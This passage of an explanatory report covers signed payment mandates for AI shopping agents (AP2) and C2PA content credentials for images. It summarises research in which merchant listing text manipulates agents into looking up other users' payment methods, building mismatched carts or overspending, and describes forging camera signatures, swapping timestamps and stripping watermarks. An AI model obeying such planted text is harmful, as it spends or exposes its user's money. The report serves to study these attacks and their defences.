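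The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, supplies this evidence with mandates, which are signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes version 0.2, released in April 2026, which added purchases made while the user is away. Each purchase needs a checkout mandate for the shop and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the payment. Each mandate can be open, setting limits on a future purchase, or closed, approving one exact purchase.

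| Mandate | What it contains | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The user's limits and the agent's public key | The user, or the agent's provider after the user approves |
| Closed, user present | One exact cart or amount | The user, or the agent's provider after the user approves |
| Closed, user away | One exact cart or amount, and a link to the open mandate | The agent, with its own key |

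Suppose the studio's owner wants twelve monitors for at most $3,000 from either of two shops, and is about to board a flight.

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate with these limits, and adds its own public key to both.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows the drafts to the owner. The owner approves them, and either the owner's credential or a key held by the agent's provider signs them.
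3. The owner boards the plane. The agent fills a cart at one of the shops with twelve monitors at $180 each, and the shop signs this checkout, which comes to $2,160.
4. The agent computes a digest of the signed checkout and puts it in a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. It links each to its open mandate and signs both.
5. The agent sends the checkout mandates to the shop and the payment mandates to the owner's credential provider, which works like a digital wallet. Each recipient checks the signatures, the links and the limits.
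6. The credential provider issues a payment token for this purchase, the shop's payment processor collects the money, and the agent receives receipts for the checkout and the payment.

The digest in step 4, which AP2 calls the checkout hash in the checkout mandate, prevents anyone from using the payment mandate for a different cart, because the digests would not match. A closed mandate works only once, so replaying it should fail. An open mandate can cover several purchases only if its limits allow it.

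If the studio later claims that it asked only for a price, the shop can produce the open mandate. The mandate is strong evidence if it was signed with the owner's own credential. If it was signed with the provider's key, the shop has to trust that the provider recorded the owner's approval honestly, since the provider could have signed without that approval.

### Valid signatures on wrong decisions

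The signatures protect the mandates, but the agent decides what to put in them after reading product pages that merchants write. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested what a dishonest merchant could do by changing only the text of its own listings. They assumed that the user, the agent and the wallet were honest. They used Google's Gemini Flash-Lite models, the default in AP2's sample agents, for their main results.

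| What the merchant's text leads the agent to do | Success rate | What the researchers' defence does |
|---|---|---|
| Look up another user's payment methods | 90% | Blocks it |
| Build a cart that doesn't match what the user saw | 56% | Blocks it |
| Choose the more expensive of the products on display | 73.3% | Flags unauthorised spending for the user to confirm |

The first two attacks are prompt injections that give the agent a command, and training can teach a model to distrust commands in web pages. The third contains only a factual claim, for example about stock, and leaves the agent to draw a conclusion. This attack worked to some extent on all seventeen versions of Google's models that the team tried, and on Google's consumer assistant. Against one of two models from other companies, it succeeded only 1.2% of the time. Louck and colleagues infer that training can probably produce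 resistance, but a buyer can't easily choose a resistant model, because neither vendor nor price is a reliable guide.

Their defence checks what the agent does with the merchant's text, without changing the text itself. It ties each lookup of payment methods to the session that requested it, so the agent can't specify someone else's account. It also compares every line of the cart with the listing that the user saw. These checks blocked the first two attacks without stopping any legitimate purchase. They can't block the third, because the more expensive product was displayed at that price. The defence can only ask the user about spending that the user's instructions did not authorise, which is little help when the user can't respond.

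Aviv and colleagues searched for weaknesses more broadly. They listed 48 threats that remain even if the cryptography is sound and every party follows AP2's rules, so that nobody can forge or swap a mandate. They rated eight as high-risk in at least one of the five ways of deploying AP2 they considered. Many arise before anyone signs, when an attacker can influence the product data, tool results or messages the agent relies on. No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so the team built its own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. The ratings are estimates of severity, and neither study shows how often such attacks happen in real shops.

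In the security document that Louck and colleagues quote, AP2's designers call preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and tell implementers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. They argue that the limits in the open mandates still keep the worst possible harm "strictly bounded", because the shop and the wallet check those limits before any money moves.

This works only if someone sets the limits. Louck and colleagues tested AP2's sample agent for purchases made with the user present. That agent sets no limits, and AP2's software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied. The sample agent for purchases made while the user is absent does set permitted shops and a price range. Limits also can't prevent the first attack, because the agent looks up payment methods before any mandate exists.

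Even well-chosen limits can allow a bad purchase. Suppose a claim in the shop's listing leads the studio's agent to choose a $240 monitor instead of the $180 model. The total rises from $2,160 to $2,880, which is still under $3,000, and the shop is on the owner's list. The purchase passes every signature and limit check, and the studio pays $720 more than it needed to. AP2's designers are right that the loss is capped, but the owner set the $3,000 limit as the most the studio would pay, not as an amount it was willing to lose. A tighter budget would reduce the possible loss but might also stop the agent from buying anything when prices rise.

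If the studio complains, the shop that wrote the claim will have a valid mandate for the more expensive monitors. To show what went wrong, the studio needs the listing as the agent read it that day. AP2's mandates don't include the listing, so the studio would have to find it in the agent's logs, if the deployer still has them.

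## Signing and checking what an AI system produces

Suppose the monitors arrive, and a week later the studio emails the shop a refund request with a picture of a cracked screen. A signature on the email would show the shop which key signed it, but not whether a camera or an image generator produced the picture. People also copy pictures out of messages, so evidence of a picture's origin has to be stored in the image file.

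The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The coalition, whose founders include Adobe, the BBC, Intel and Microsoft, dates its founding to 2021. C2PA (2025) defines provenance as the facts about a file's history. The standard puts those facts in a manifest, a signed block of information attached to the file. The public name for the result is "Content Credentials".

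### From generator to editor to viewer

Imagine that someone at the studio made the picture with an image generator, and that every tool along the way follows the standard.

1. The generator writes assertions, which are statements about the file. They include the action `c2pa.created`, the name of the software, and a source type of `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, the standard's term for the output of an AI model.
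2. The generator computes a hash of the file's bytes and adds it to the manifest. If someone moves the manifest to another picture, the hash won't match.
3. The company that runs the generator signs the assertions and the hash, and attaches its certificate. It can also get a timestamp from an independent service.
4. The person opens the picture in an editor and crops it. This changes the bytes, so the first hash no longer matches. The editor keeps the first manifest as part of the file's history and adds a second one, with its own assertions, a new hash and a signature under its own certificate.
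5. The shop loads the picture into a validator, a program that checks manifests.

The validator finds the newest manifest, verifies its signature, and checks that the signer has a valid certificate that appears on a trust list. It then computes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest, as the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes. It also checks the older manifest. If everything matches, the shop learns that an AI model made the picture and that someone later cropped it, and can refuse the refund.

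### Whom the signature identifies

The first signature belongs to the company behind the generator and the second to the maker of the editor, so neither identifies the person who wanted the refund. C2PA bases trust on the identity of the software or device that assembled the manifest. A camera's signature can be more specific, because a manufacturer may load a certificate onto each camera, but it doesn't show who took the picture.

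*Identity Assertion*, a 2024 companion to the C2PA specification, describes an optional assertion that lets a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and tie it to a file. A deployer could also include an agent ID that leads to the session's logs. C2PA no longer defines how to express an identity, so anyone checking the file has to find out which scheme the signer used and how carefully it checks identities.

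A manifest can expose its author even if it doesn't name them. McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, describes evidence that investigators or anyone else can link pictures from one device through details such as the versions of editing tools, even when each picture has its own certificate. Someone who uses a public website to check a file also gives that site the whole file and their network address.

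A valid manifest shows that a particular signer made certain statements about this exact file. It doesn't prove that the content is true, so the shop still has to decide whether to believe the signer. Even an unaltered photo signed by the camera could show somebody else's broken monitor.

### The camera that signed a picture it had not taken

A signature can pass validation even when the signer is wrong about the content, as happened with Nikon's Z6 III camera. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released a software update that let the camera sign its photographs under C2PA. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to make it sign a photograph taken with another camera, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes. The Z6 III has a mode that merges two exposures into one picture. Horshack took a photograph with a camera that had no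 C2PA function, moved the memory card to the Z6 III, and merged the photograph with a black frame shot on the Z6 III with the lens cap on. The Z6 III signed the result, and a public validator accepted it.

A few weeks later, Horshack got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. Nikon had already suspended the service by then, and it later revoked every certificate it had issued.

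| Stage | What Nikon or its camera did | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | The camera signed a picture from another source | The camera did not check where the pixels came from; the hash, signature and certificate were all in order |
| Suspension | Nikon stopped giving certificates to new users | Cameras that already held a certificate kept signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud |
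| Revocation | Nikon invalidated all the certificates | Validators did not look up whether Nikon had revoked the certificate |

The last failure was outside Nikon's control. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that C2PA's software could check for revocation, but the available validators did not do so by default. When Horshack forced the check, his forgeries failed it. Nikon also warned honest photographers that the credentials on their own pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance.

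Nikon announced the revocation in September 2025, and Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues date the revocation itself to November in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). When they checked a forged image in 2026, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The service was still off on 25 August 2026 (Nikon Rumors, *Nikon Image Space is no more*, 2026).

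Fixing one camera mode won't solve the general problem that the owner of a signing device has physical control of it and may want to make it sign a fake. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) shows an AI-generated image signed by a phone camera app that has the highest security rating in C2PA's certification programme. An owner can also photograph a fake image on a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* advertises a depth check against this for still images, but that check wouldn't have helped with a picture that entered the camera on a memory card.

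Signing on a company's own servers is safer because users can't tamper with the machines. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't give high-confidence results, and that manufacturers need to build a protected area into the hardware. A shop should therefore trust "our image generator made this" from a well-run service more than "a camera took this" from a customer's device. This is a problem for the refund claim, which depends on whether a camera took the photo.

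### Weaknesses in the standard itself

Golaszewski and colleagues, who include an NSA researcher, analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the C2PA specification, several validators and the certification programme. They concluded that C2PA does not meet its own security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures.

The most serious finding by Golaszewski and colleagues is that the specification makes revocation checks optional, so the default settings in the Nikon case broke no rule. The designers made the checks optional to protect privacy, because the only kind the specification permits, an online query about a single certificate, can reveal who is examining what. The researchers recommend that validators instead download a list of all revoked certificates and search it privately, but the specification forbids this method.

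They also found that an attacker can replace a timestamp. The timestamping service signs the manifest's signature together with the time, but nothing in the manifest refers back to the timestamp. An attacker can therefore remove the timestamp and attach a new one, and validators will display the new date without a warning. An honest service certifies only the current time, so the attacker can make a signature look newer but not older. To make a false refund claim, the studio could take a signed photograph of a screen that broke last year and attach a timestamp from after the delivery. The shop would notice only if the photograph also contained a signed capture date.

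Validators also gave contradictory results on files other than Nikon's, sometimes about whether AI had made the image. One cause is missing information, such as the version of the specification that a manifest follows. Another is that the rules leave validators a lot of freedom. In a dispute, each side could present results from a certified validator that support its case.

Two further problems affect anyone who wants to keep signed files as evidence:

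- The hash can skip parts of a file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the location out of the hash so that users can remove it later. The researchers changed the location in a signed photograph, and a certified validator displayed the false one without objecting.
- Files can stop validating. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed it. Expired certificates are part of the reason for such failures.

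None of this lets an outsider put new pixels under an existing signature, but a validator's green tick covers less than most viewers would assume. A shop that wants to use a manifest in a dispute should keep the original file, not a re-saved copy, and turn on revocation checking. As with the signed order, it should also have an independent party timestamp the file together with the certificates and the validator's result.

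C2PA version 2.3, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but the researchers say that version 2.4, from April, addresses none of their concerns. C2PA had posted no reply on its news page by late August. It adopted stricter trust rules on 1 January 2026, when it froze its interim trust list in favour of one tied to the certification programme. Certificates in that programme now reflect how secure the signing device is.

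Researchers disagree about how much that programme adds. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded C2PA, present it as a foundation for high-confidence checking. Golaszewski and colleagues found that it relied largely on companies' reports about their own products and did not examine how the products worked. They studied an early version, so the programme may have improved since. But Buchanan's forgery came later and used a product with the top rating.

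### Recovering a manifest that someone removed

A dishonest studio can delete a manifest more easily than forge one. C2PA states that it offers no protection against complete removal, and taking a screenshot is enough to remove the manifest. The shop can't conclude anything from a missing manifest, because most pictures in circulation don't have one.

A watermark can help because it sits in the pixels. The generator makes small changes to the image that people can't see but a decoder can read, and these changes spell out an ID. The company stores the manifest in a database under the same ID. Anyone who later finds the picture without its manifest can then do the following:

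1. Run the decoder on the picture and read the ID.
2. Look up the manifest in the database.
3. Verify the manifest's signature.
4. Compute the picture's hash and compare it with the one in the manifest.

Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results that a check of manifest, watermark and fingerprint could produce. They found only two ways to reach high confidence. Either the attached manifest is valid and matches the file, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches.

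The fourth step limits how useful recovery is, because the hash changes whenever software compresses or resizes the picture, even if it looks the same. A watermark can survive these changes, but the recovered manifest then no longer matches the file. Young and colleagues would not present such a result to the public as reliable, though an investigator could still use it as a lead. If the database also holds a small copy of the original, the investigator can compare the two pictures by eye.

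Fingerprinting doesn't change the picture. The company computes a "soft" hash of the picture and stores it in a database. Unlike the hashes used in signatures, a soft hash stays the same after minor edits. An attacker can't remove the fingerprint, because anyone can recompute it from the picture. But different pictures can have the same soft hash, so a person needs to review the matches, and Young and colleagues reserve the method for forensic work. The NSA and partner agencies (2025) call the combination of manifest, watermark and fingerprint "Durable Content Credentials".

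Young and colleagues cite methods that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality, and they expect a state's intelligence service to defeat all three techniques. They also advise against publishing a watermark decoder without extra safeguards, since attackers could use it to check whether they had removed a watermark. Text is even harder to mark reliably, because manifests work only in formats such as PDF and Office documents, and paraphrasing can destroy a watermark.

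### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

Two sources of evidence can also conflict. For *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (March 2026), Nemecek, He and colleagues generated 500 images with an AI model and gave each one a 256-bit watermark. They then signed two sets of copies, one with an honest manifest that disclosed the AI model and one with a manifest that mentioned only editing in "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left out the source type.

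All the signatures verified. A public validator described the same picture as AI-generated under the first manifest and as human-edited under the second, because it did not check for the watermark. It warned that it didn't recognise the issuer of the certificate, which the researchers had made themselves. They expect a certificate from a trusted tool to remove that warning, but did not test one.

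Nemecek and colleagues say that the specification permits this omission. C2PA's implementation guidance seems to forbid it, since it requires every manifest to record whether the tool created the file or opened an existing one, and to give a source type for newly created content. By that rule, a manifest that lists only an edit is incomplete. But the rule doesn't prevent the omission if the studio strips the generator's manifest before opening the picture in an editor. The editor can then accurately record that it opened an existing file, with no record that AI made the picture.

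The researchers propose checking both layers and flagging any file whose watermark indicates AI while its manifest doesn't. They counted a watermark as present if at least 192 of its 256 bits were correct. An unmarked image would match about 128 by chance, so accidental matches should be extremely rare. The combined check correctly classified all 3,500 test images, including 1,500 that the team had compressed, cropped or degraded to mimic a screenshot before signing.

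That perfect score comes from favourable conditions. The team used one very robust watermark, controlled both the signing and the checking, and tested no genuine camera photographs with valid manifests. If an attacker removes the watermark, the only evidence left is the false manifest, which the combined check accepts.

A conflict also doesn't show which side is right. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to make one trivial change to a genuine photograph, so that a crude detector labels the whole picture as AI-generated. If the studio's monitor really did crack, but someone used an AI tool to remove dust from the photograph, the shop might wrongly refuse the refund. Young and colleagues recommend that validators show where the picture was edited, with a thumbnail of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters.

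### What the law requires

These checks depend on generators marking their output, and many do not. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels.

According to Young and colleagues (January 2026), the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, video, images and text from August 2026, as far as is technically feasible, in a machine-readable format that lets others detect the content as AI-generated or manipulated. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice on how to comply was still being prepared in January 2026, so providers should check the current text of the Act and the code for exact dates and exceptions. Pagano (2026), in the web developer's guide *Drupal and C2PA*, interprets the obligation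 for publishers as a visible label, with a signature as extra evidence.

A mark that satisfies this description only has to show that AI was involved, which would help the shop reject the picture but not find out who made it. California's AI Transparency Act, as it stood in January 2026, also requires the hidden mark to include the provider's name, the system's version and the date of creation. From January 2027, large online platforms must also detect provenance data that follows a recognised standard, keep it where feasible and let users inspect it. Young and colleagues worry that this could backfire, because platforms might also display unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit.
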